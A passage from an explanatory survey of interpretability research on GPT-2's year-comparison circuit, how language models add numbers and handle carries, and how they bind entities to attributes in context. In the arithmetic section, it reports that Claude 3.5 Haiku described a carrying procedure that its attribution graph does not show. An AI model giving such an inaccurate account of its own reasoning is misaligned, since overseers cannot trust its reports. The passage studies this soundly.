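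### A concept of "greater than" or a stored pattern

A circuit that makes years after 32 more likely might reflect a general ability to compare numbers, or it might be a memorized table with an entry for each two-digit token. To investigate, the researchers tried other prompts and measured how much of the model's performance on them the original circuit recovered.

| Prompt | Should continue with | GPT-2 small favours | Year circuit |
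|---|---|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | a larger number | larger numbers | recovers 98.8% |
| A price range in dollars, from 17YY to 17 | a larger number | larger numbers | recovers 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | a larger number | larger numbers | recovers 67.8% |
| "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | a smaller number | larger numbers | recovers over 90% |
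| "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | a smaller number | larger numbers | recovers over 90% |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | a larger number | YY itself | not used |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | a smaller number | numbers on both sides of YY | not used |

On the rising sequence, adding MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 raised the recovery to 90.3%. So the circuit works on prompts about prices and plain lists of numbers, sometimes with extra components. But it also produces later years when the sentence asks for the year an event *started*, and it isn't used for the one prompt that states a comparison in words. Even in short sequences of random four-digit numbers, where any continuation would do, the model mostly predicted a number larger than the last one, using the same circuit. GPT-2 small therefore seems to be counting upwards more than using the meaning of the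 sentence.

These failures are evidence about what triggers the circuit, but they don't show how the MLPs, once triggered, get from 32 to "33 and above". A model could have a general way of comparing numbers and still apply it in the wrong places. The successes don't show how the MLPs make the comparison either. In all of these prompts, a two-digit token completes a number whose first digits are given, so a table of two-digit tokens would handle prices just as well as years.

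Evidence for something more general would be an internal number line that the MLPs make use of. Hanna and colleagues looked for one with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the two main directions, the inputs to MLP 8 are arranged in order of start year. So are the outputs of head 7.10, while those of head 7.8, which is not in the circuit, are not. The order is largely present in the token embeddings already, so the heads mostly move it rather than create it. (Models that do arithmetic also turn out to have periodic representations of numbers, which a two-dimensional plot may not reveal.)

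However, the model does not seem to depend much on this order. Removing the directions found by the analysis hardly changed its performance. A stronger intervention erased everything about the start year that a linear classifier could read from the heads' outputs, but the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies between memorisation and generalisation. They acknowledge that the MLPs may be a lookup table, but point out that the model still has to recognise a suitable context and find the right number to look up.

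### The same MLP in terms of features

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, re-examined MLP 10 to see whether transcoder features describe its computation more simply than neurons do. They used the prompt "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" with all 100 values of YY. On a single prompt, they traced the important MLP 10 features back through head 9.1 to earlier features, in agreement with the original circuit.

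They also checked this connection using only the weights. They took the features whose activation varied most across the 100 prompts and looked for the early features that feed them most strongly through head 9.1. The tokens that most activate those early features included two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance.

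The three most variable features behave much like the invented neurons A and B. Each responds to start years in a certain range, making later years more likely and earlier years less likely. A few such features with different ranges would add up to an approximate comparison. This description is much tidier than the neuron-level one, but it is equally consistent with a coarse lookup table and a general rule.

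To compare the two descriptions, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the k most variable features of the transcoder, or the k most variable neurons of MLP 10, and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. The score dropped sharply when the 24th feature was included. This feature raises all years about equally, so it doesn't help the model compare them, and the drop went away when the researchers removed that feature. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP.

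The test may also have been a little unfair to the neurons. A unit can vary a lot between prompts without affecting the answer, as the 24th feature did. Hanna and colleagues had instead ranked neurons by their effect on the task, and their top ten already gave a rough comparison of the years.

### Other searches for the heads

In *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) searched for the heads again with a different method. They split a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, then carried the two parts separately through the later layers. This estimates how much the head contributes to any later component, and it takes about one pass through the model. They searched only for heads and left every MLP running.

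Under these conditions, the full model scored 0.817 on probability difference, the published heads 0.768 and the newly found heads 0.761. In a statistical test, the new set was also more faithful than most random sets of heads, including much larger ones. Two selections can do almost equally well, which is a reason not to treat the published list as the only answer. Hsu and colleagues don't list their own heads for this task, so it is unclear how much the two sets differ. They probably overlap a lot, since the method's ranking of heads agreed closely with the published circuits.

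A score of 0.768 is also hard to judge without knowing what the model scores with no heads. The paper gives −2.095 for that case, which is impossible for a measure that can't go below −1. The same figure appears in the results for another task, so it may be a copying error.

Later work mostly treats the published heads as the correct answer when testing new methods. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained a small autoencoder on ten prompts, half of which had an impossible ending such as "from 2024 to 19". They selected heads whose outputs looked different on the possible prompts, and recovered the published set better than ACDC did. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, learned how much noise they could add to each head before the model's output changed. Their method beat ACDC at recovering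 the name circuit but did worse on the year circuit. They suggest this may be because the year task has no single right answer.

A low score of this kind could mean that the method missed something, or that it found other heads that work equally well. The list of heads used for scoring is also not entirely reliable. The eight heads that Hsu and colleagues used include 6.1, which Hanna and colleagues say was not in their original circuit and is needed only for the rising sequence of numbers.

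## How language models do arithmetic

The year task accepts dozens of answers, so a rough rule does well on it, but "36 + 59 =" has only one right answer. A model could find it with a *general procedure*, which applies the same few steps to every pair of numbers. Or it could combine many *partial rules*, such as one for sums in the nineties and another for sums of an even and an odd number. It would then answer with the number most strongly supported by the applicable rules combined. Memorisation is the extreme case, with a separate rule for each addition problem.

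Most of the models in this section can't directly use the digit-by-digit method children learn at school. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has a single token for each whole number up to 361, and Llama3-8B has one for each number up to 999. These models receive 36 as one symbol, not as a 3 followed by a 6, so any information about the tens and units has to come from the vector the model has learned for that symbol.

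### Where the model computes the sum

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) traced the flow of information in GPT-J. It applied activation patching to pairs of questions with different operands, one attention layer or MLP and one position at a time, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Patching had a large effect in the first MLP at the operands and, at the last token, in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

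A component could matter because it carries the operands or the result. To distinguish these, the experiment was repeated with pairs of problems that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, a component should lose its effect if it carries the result but keep it if it carries the operands. The effect of the MLPs around layer 20 dropped sharply, while the attention layers kept much the same pattern. So attention seems to bring the operands to the last token, where the MLPs turn them into a result. The operator takes a similar route.

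In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used the logit lens and found the same division of labour between attention layers and MLPs in GPT-NeoX-20B, which adds well. The first operand was the top prediction after some attention layer in 49% of sums, and the second in 45%, but neither was ever near the top after an MLP. GPT-2 XL, which can't do simple sums, didn't show this division. Comparing two models can't establish that the division explains the difference in ability, especially since GPT-NeoX-20B is more than ten times the size of GPT-2 XL.

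### Numbers as waves

These experiments show where the model does the calculation but not how. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They then measured how much each layer raised or lowered the logit of each number. In many layers, the effect rose and fell at regular intervals along the number line. For "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and other layers raised the logits of all numbers ending in 8, the last digit of the answer, 108.

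A Fourier transform breaks such a pattern down into waves of different periods. A wave of period 2 separates even from odd numbers, and a wave of period 10 separates numbers by their last digit. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Very long waves also appeared, and these favoured numbers of roughly the right size.

The model needs both long-period and short-period waves. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is much lower at 8 and 308, which helps rule them out, but it is almost exactly as high at 107. A wave of period 2 that peaks at 108 is at its lowest at 107, though it is equally high at 8, 108 and 308. In this example, the sum of the five strongest waves peaked at 108.

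Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of the model need which waves by filtering them out of the layers' outputs. Removing the short waves from the MLPs or the long waves from the attention layers did not hurt performance. They conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly works out remainders. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-J, where attention mostly delivers the operands. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their model only on addition, which may have changed what its MLPs and attention layers each do.

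The waves probably come from ordinary pretraining. The same network trained on addition from scratch showed none of the short waves and was less accurate, but it reached perfect test accuracy when given pretrained token embeddings. Embeddings from many other pretrained models also contain strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned these waves into a proposal for a complete procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, without fine-tuning. They describe the vector for a number a as

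C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), and so on for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix fitted to the model. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that it goes round once every T steps. A circle combined with the straight line a makes a helix, like a number line wound round a cylinder, and here four circles share one line.

If the model adds by rotation, it adds the two numbers' angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

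| Period | Degrees per unit | 36 | 59 | Total angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 180 | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72 | 72 | 288 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36 | 216 | 324 | 180 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 129.6 | 212.4 | 342 | its last two digits are 95 |

On the circle of period 10, 216 and 324 degrees add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn past 180 degrees, the position of 5. The model doesn't have to carry a digit, because the circle of period 100 represents the tens. In principle, that circle could supply both digits, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94. Neighbours are much farther apart on the smaller circles. The straight line then distinguishes 95 from 195, which has the same position on all four circles.

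There is good evidence that GPT-J represents numbers as a helix. Researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the vector at that number with the helix fit for the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for a principal-component approximation with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. In some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum matched the model's state at the last token better than 27 principal components did.

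They also assigned roles to GPT-J's components. Eleven important heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the operands' helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 use those helices to build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

The step in the middle is still missing. Adding two angles takes a formula such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 216 and 324 degrees, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which rounds to −1, the cosine of 180 degrees. The formula multiplies quantities from the two operands together, whereas an MLP neuron adds up its inputs and then applies a fixed function. Several neurons together could approximate the product. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model does something like this, but they say they could not isolate it. They showed that the operands' helices are the input and the sum's helix is the output, and inferred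 the rotation that connects them.

### Addition by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They examined individual neurons at the last token. In the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers.

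The researchers plotted the activation of each of these neurons for every pair of operands and used the logit lens to see which numbers the neuron promotes. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those numbers. Others respond to operands in a certain range, to a remainder, to a pattern of digits or to two equal operands. An automatic procedure compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts that fit a simple rule, and found a matching rule for 91% of the important neurons.

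On this account, the model answers 36 + 59 by adding up weak preferences. Suppose that only three rules apply and each adds 1 to the logits of the numbers it favours:

| Rule | 85 | 94 | 95 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 90 and 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even plus odd gives an odd result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

None of these rules adds 36 and 59 by itself, but together they lead the model to answer 95. Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics" and describe it as something between an algorithm and memorisation.

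Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covers from 95% by an average of 29 points, and usually lowered accuracy on other sums by less. Zeroing neurons for several rules that applied to a given sum lowered accuracy much more than zeroing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

These results make it very likely that the neurons matter for the sums they respond to, but are weaker evidence against a general procedure. The researchers had selected neurons that are active on certain sums and push the answer in a suitable direction, so removing them should hurt those sums even if the neurons all belong to one larger mechanism.

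The account also doesn't explain well why the model makes mistakes. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama3-8B, the wrong answers had more matching neurons, although they should have had fewer if the model simply lacked rules for some sums. The matching neurons did contribute slightly less to the right answer when the model failed, but a slight average difference can't explain much about particular errors.

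### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents an attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The graph contains two parallel paths. On one, features for the approximate size of the operands lead to features for the approximate size of the sum. On the other, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths select 95.

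This division into size and last digit resembles the division into long and short waves in GPT-2 XL. But the feature for 6 and 9 looks more like an entry in a table of last digits than like a rotation. The graph is compatible with both accounts. Like any attribution graph, it describes a substitute model on a single prompt.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, but the graph shows no such steps. The model was presumably trained on many human explanations of addition, and it can produce another one without access to its own calculation. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it got the answer.

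### How far the accounts disagree

Two of the accounts cover some of the same models, and their descriptions of single neurons overlap heavily. For example, the input to a neuron in GPT-J might rise and fall with the sum in a wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say this neuron reads from the helix, while the other account would say it implements the rule "the result ends in 5". Both can be true, because the first describes the form of the input and the second describes when the neuron is active and what it promotes. Similarly, a neuron can implement a rule for results from 90 to 99 if its input follows a longer wave that activates it only near the peak.

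The accounts differ more on how the neurons work together. Rotation requires an intermediate result, the helix for the sum, which later layers use. In a pure bag of rules, each neuron could respond to the operands and write directly to the logits. GPT-J shows signs of an intermediate result, since its important neurons mostly respond to the separate operands up to layer 18 and to the sum from layer 19. However, Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that respond to one operand and write features for later layers to use, so their bag of rules has some internal structure too.

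If addition is rotation around a circle, subtraction is rotation in the other direction, so one mechanism could serve both, and one would expect them to share most of their neurons. In Llama3-8B, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation. But in GPT-J, replacing a number's vector with its helix fit worked almost as well for subtracting 23 as using the real vector (7.05 against 7.45). Together, these results suggest that the operations share a representation of numbers but use partly separate machinery.

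The helix did worse than the principal components on multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) and on integer division. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, although Llama got 98% of sums correct and the others about 80%. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's different type of MLP may be responsible, and they allow that rotation may be one of several methods.

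The wave account fits a newer model, Gemma4-12B-it, even less well. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found a set of 22 directions in the model where swapping values between two runs also swaps their answers. The 11 directions that best matched waves recovered only 23% of the full set's effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. The measurement came from layer 43 of 48, just before the model writes its answer, so waves could play a larger part in earlier layers. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that every model represents numbers the way the 2025 study found.

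### The same sum in digits, words and code

A general procedure for addition should not depend on the question's format. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters use the same neurons across formats. They identified the most important neurons separately for plain arithmetic, word problems and Python code, using only problems that the model got right. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank when they included less important ones.

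They then found problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 of these neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from its activations. The shared circuit is well supported for the late layers, but the experiment does not establish the cause of the failures. By those layers, the successful run has largely worked out its answer, so copying its neuron activations into the failed run may just transfer that answer. The original error could have happened earlier, for instance when the model was extracting the operands from the text. The researchers did not include attention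 or the early layers in their search.

Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Partial matches were much more common than expected by chance.

Writing the numbers themselves as words is a harder test. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from six families on addition and subtraction problems with two or three numbers. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English number words, 17.9% with Spanish and 6.8% with Italian. For each format, they identified the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to the model's own answer, right or wrong.

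Across languages, overlap with the units for digits followed the same order as accuracy. It was largest in English, at 14.5% of all the units in either set, and about half that in Spanish and Italian. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). With 13 models, these correlations are imprecise, and the Italian result was not statistically significant.

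The method also worked for individual problems. When a problem written in words barely engaged the units for digits, the model almost always got it wrong. When it did engage them, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. This makes sense if the calculation needs these units but other steps, such as reading the number words, can also fail. It also fits the results on Llama-3, where the researchers chose neurons using problems the models had solved.

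For English problems in Llama-3.1-8B, circuit use predicted correctness about as well as the model's uncertainty over its next token (11.0% of the variance explained, against 11.9% for uncertainty). Uncertainty was clearly the better predictor in Spanish and Italian. The method only locates units, as de Varda and colleagues acknowledge, so a shared bag of rules would produce these results just as well as a shared procedure.

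### Longer sums and carrying

Models such as Qwen3 and Gemma use a separate token for each digit, so they write the answer to a long sum one digit at a time. They write from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so before writing the first digit the model has to compute whether the later columns will produce a carry that changes it.

The model may often work out both digits of a two-digit answer before it writes the first. Of the 22 directions in Gemma4-12B-it, Juan and colleagues identified 13 that barely affect the next digit. For pairs of answers with the same first digit, swapping the values in these 13 directions left the first digit unchanged and changed the second to match the other answer in 77.6% of cases.

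Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied carrying in Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and rounds it down to get the carry. If r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on, then

carry potential = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

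In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The potential at the hundreds is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6. A small error in 1.51 would not change the carry, but if the potential were 0.99, the same error could produce a carry of 1 instead of 0, and the digit would be off by one.

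The model often made off-by-one errors when the potential was close to a whole number, but rarely when it was halfway between two. A curve based on assumed random noise of about 0.05 in the estimate fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80).

The error rates alone don't prove that the model uses a continuous quantity. A model that used only the nearest one or two columns to the right would also make many of its mistakes near whole numbers, where more distant columns determine the carry. Wen and colleagues found more direct evidence by moving the activations along a direction from states with a lower carry towards states with a higher one, which changed the digit the model favoured. States near a threshold needed a smaller shift than states far from one.

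The study also used small classifiers to read the column total and the carry from the final layer, and corrected the model's answer whenever it did not match their outputs. The model alone got 86.3% of digits right. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while supplying the true column total and leaving the carry to the classifier gave only 90.5%. The model thus adds single columns reliably, and its errors come mainly from carrying. How it estimates the carry is unknown, because the study examined mostly the final layer and did not look for a circuit.

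Adding three numbers is difficult even when each is a single token. GPT-NeoX-20B got at most 12% of such problems right. In 62% of these problems, Baeumel and colleagues found at most one operand at the last token using the logit lens, so the model may not have brought together the numbers it needed. But the logit lens also missed an operand in most of the two-number problems that this model handles well, so missing one here is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

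Multiplication is the largest gap in this research. The bag of heuristics covers products small enough to fit in one token, and copying shared neurons between formats corrected 80 to 85% of failures on them. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of the available products under 1,000 as plain arithmetic and 96.9% as Python code, and nobody has explained why code helps so much. The school method for longer products requires computing partial products, each with its own carries, and adding them up. None of these studies identifies where a model would compute or store these partial products, and none of the proposed mechanisms for addition obviously extends to them.

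## How models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity

After "Ann lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Bob lives in", the right next word is "Rome". Both cities follow the word "in", so an induction head that searches for earlier copies of "in" finds two matches and can't distinguish between them. The model also needs information about which city goes with which person. Researchers use the term *binding* for the link a prompt makes between an entity (Bob) and its attribute (Rome).

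Binding differs from recalling a fact, such as that the Louvre is in Paris, which a model learns during training and stores in its weights. The weights don't specify where this particular Bob lives, so the link must exist in the activations that the model computes as it reads. Binding also differs from updating a state. If the prompt goes on to say that Ann and Bob swap homes, the original links no longer give the right answer, and the model has to change them or account for the swap later.

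### Tags shared by an entity and its attribute

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied binding mainly in LLaMA-30B. A typical prompt stated that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked where one of them lives. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and then recall Thailand's capital.

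They propose that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, called a *binding ID*, and adds it to the vectors of both members. For an entity e and an attribute a in pair number k:

entity vector = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute vector = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent the content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand". The b terms are the tag, which has one form for entities and another for attributes. The tag depends on k but not on the content. When a question mentions Bob, the model searches for the attribute whose tag matches Bob's.

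If this is right, each item's activations should contain only its content and its tag, so replacing one item should not disturb the pairing. Feng and Steinhardt call this property *factorizability*. To test it, they ran the model on a second prompt with other people and countries, and copied the activations at its first country, say Japan, to the position of "France" in the original prompt. The model answered as if Alice lived in the capital of Japan, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. "Japan" and "France" both belonged to the first pair, so they had the same tag. When the researchers also replaced Alice's activations with those of the first person in the second prompt, the model linked that person to Japan and barely favored any answer about Alice over the others.

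The second property is *position independence*, which means that the model matches tags rather than positions in the text. In these models, position enters the computation only when attention heads compare queries with keys, so researchers can change where an activation appears to be without changing the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the apparent positions of the two people in small steps until they had traded places. If position carried the binding, the answers would have swapped, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries made the later country slightly more likely, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a general bias towards later text.

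These tests move whole activations, so they are only indirect evidence for a separate tag. A more direct test changed the tag alone. The researchers estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over 500 prompts, which cancels out the content. They then added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, or did the same with the people. The table gives the share of answers that still agreed with the original prompt.

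| Tags exchanged between | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The two countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The two people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers because the tags for Alice and France matched again. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

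The tags also transferred between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, the researchers removed the tags and inserted ones estimated from prompts about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for tags from the original task. With no tags or random ones, it was about 0.3, roughly chance. In the Pythia and LLaMA families, the mechanism was more reliable in larger models. It is not universal, since a 13-billion-parameter model tied the answer letters of multiple-choice questions directly to the answer text.

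### Tags as places in an order

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) investigated what distinguishes one tag from another. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M...") and ended with "Box Z contains the". They applied principal component analysis to the activations at the box label in that last phrase. In layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the boxes lay along one direction in the order the prompt introduced them, regardless of their labels. Dai and colleagues call a box's place in this order its *ordering ID*.

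Dai and colleagues then moved the activation for the first box along this direction. In one prompt, the boxes contained coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. Moving the activation by one to six steps changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", respectively. The answers mostly advance by one box per step, but "map" appears twice and "coat" never does. They explain that each place in the order covers a range along this direction, so a step of fixed size may stay within one range or jump over the next. Across many prompts, each object's logit peaked at roughly the expected number of steps. They found similar directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

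A tag can encode order and still be independent of position. Similarly, cloakroom tickets are numbered in the order the coats arrive, and a coat keeps its number when someone moves it to another hook.

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the attention heads that use this information. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, describe the circuit as four groups of heads. On the prompt "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1. Box 1 contains the", they act as follows:

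1. In early layers, heads at the first "1" attend to the phrase about the peach and write the object's place in the order.
2. In middle layers, heads at the second "1" attend to the first "1" and copy that place.
3. Also in middle layers, heads at the final "the" attend to the second "1" and copy the place again.
4. In later layers, other heads at "the" use it to attend to "peach" and raise its logit.

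The last group does much the same job as the name movers in GPT-2 small, which copy whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 small, too, the signal that determined where the name movers attended depended more on a name's position than on the name itself.

Fine-tuning seems to improve this circuit without replacing it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, summarise the 2024 result as a sharpening of the same positional mechanism. Dai and colleagues found the ordering direction in both ordinary pretrained models and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code.

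*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) extended this account to stories about what characters believe. Oh and Demberg (2026) explain in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* that a *lookback* has three parts. A later token holds a *pointer* that matches an *address* held by an earlier token. The match makes attention return to the earlier token and read the information there, called the *payload*.

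Steele and colleagues illustrate the belief study, which used Llama-3-70B, with a story in which Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model links each character, container and drink by their order in the story. When a question mentions Bob and the jar, the model uses them as a two-part pointer to find the drink's place in that order, then uses that place to retrieve the word "beer". A separate lookback mechanism handles what one character can see another doing, but the information it retrieves is only partly understood.

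Programs pose a similar problem, called *variable binding*, because a line such as "x = 3" ties a value to a name. Steele and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu, Geiger and Millière of a transformer trained on symbolic programs. The transformer learned to use the residual stream as addressable memory, with specialised heads moving information between positions.

### Three routes to the same answer

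Retrieval by order explained models' answers well in prompts with two or three pairs, but less well in prompts with seven, such as those of Dai and colleagues. In October 2025, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order alone explains behaviour poorly in longer lists. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and distinguished three ways of finding an answer:

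- The *positional* route looks for the item in the right place, such as the second group.
- The *lexical* route looks for the item that goes with the entity named in the question, such as Ann.
- The *reflexive* route uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has already found.

A transformer needs something like the reflexive route when the answer comes before the entity in the question. In "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the activations at "Tim" contain nothing about tea that a lexical search could match, because attention can't look ahead. An earlier step has to work out that Tim is the answer and pass on a pointer to him.

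All three routes normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers constructed pairs of prompts on which they disagree:

- Original prompt: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the original, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. What the model answers then depends on which kind of information it uses:

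| Route | Information from the second prompt | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | the group containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | no effect | tea |

With 20 groups in the prompt, the positional route dominated in gemma-2-2b-it only when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of answers. Many other answers came from groups close to the right place, so the positional signal was present but imprecise. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that LLaMA-13B confused pairs whose tags were too close together.

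The other two routes mattered more in the middle of the list, and the dominant one depended on where the answer came within its group. In groups of three, the model relied mainly on the reflexive route when the answer came first and on the lexical route when it came last, and used both when it came second.

The reflexive result could also occur if the copied activation already contained the answer, "pie", instead of a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer, "cod", did not occur in the original prompt. Copying at the same layer no longer produced the second prompt's answer, as expected if the activation held a pointer, since the original prompt had no "cod" to point to. Copying one layer later did produce "cod", so the model can give an answer that is missing from the prompt.

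They combined the routes in a formula that gives a score to each group i:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L · [i = i_L] + w_R · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups favoured by the positional, lexical and reflexive routes. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ changes with the place in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive routes each support a single group. The researchers fitted the weights w and the width σ to the results of their interventions. Like σ, w_L and w_R can vary with the place in the list.

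On held-out data from gemma-2-2b-it, the similarity between the formula's probabilities and the model's was 0.95 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Using the positional route alone, with all the probability on one group, gave 0.44, which was worse than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. Leaving out the reflexive route lowered the score to 0.69 when the answer came first in its group, and leaving out the lexical route lowered it to 0.75 when the answer came last. The researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 150 interventions for each combination of places, so the 0.95 means the formula fits average behaviour well, but doesn't establish that it predicts individual answers equally well.

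Inserting filler sentences between the groups also changed the balance between the routes. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical route was weaker and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. This may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Despite this mixture, it may be possible to read a model's bindings from a limited set of directions. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a binding subspace that kept its overall structure when the researchers shuffled the text, and moving activations within it still changed the model's answers. The paper suggests using the subspace to monitor what a model has inferred, such as whether it has linked "CEO" with "female" when the text implies this but a stereotype suggests otherwise.

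### Objects that move

In the box prompts so far, the contents of the boxes never change. Tang and colleagues added operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". A model could update a record of every box's contents after each sentence, or it could gather the relevant information for one box only after the question appears.

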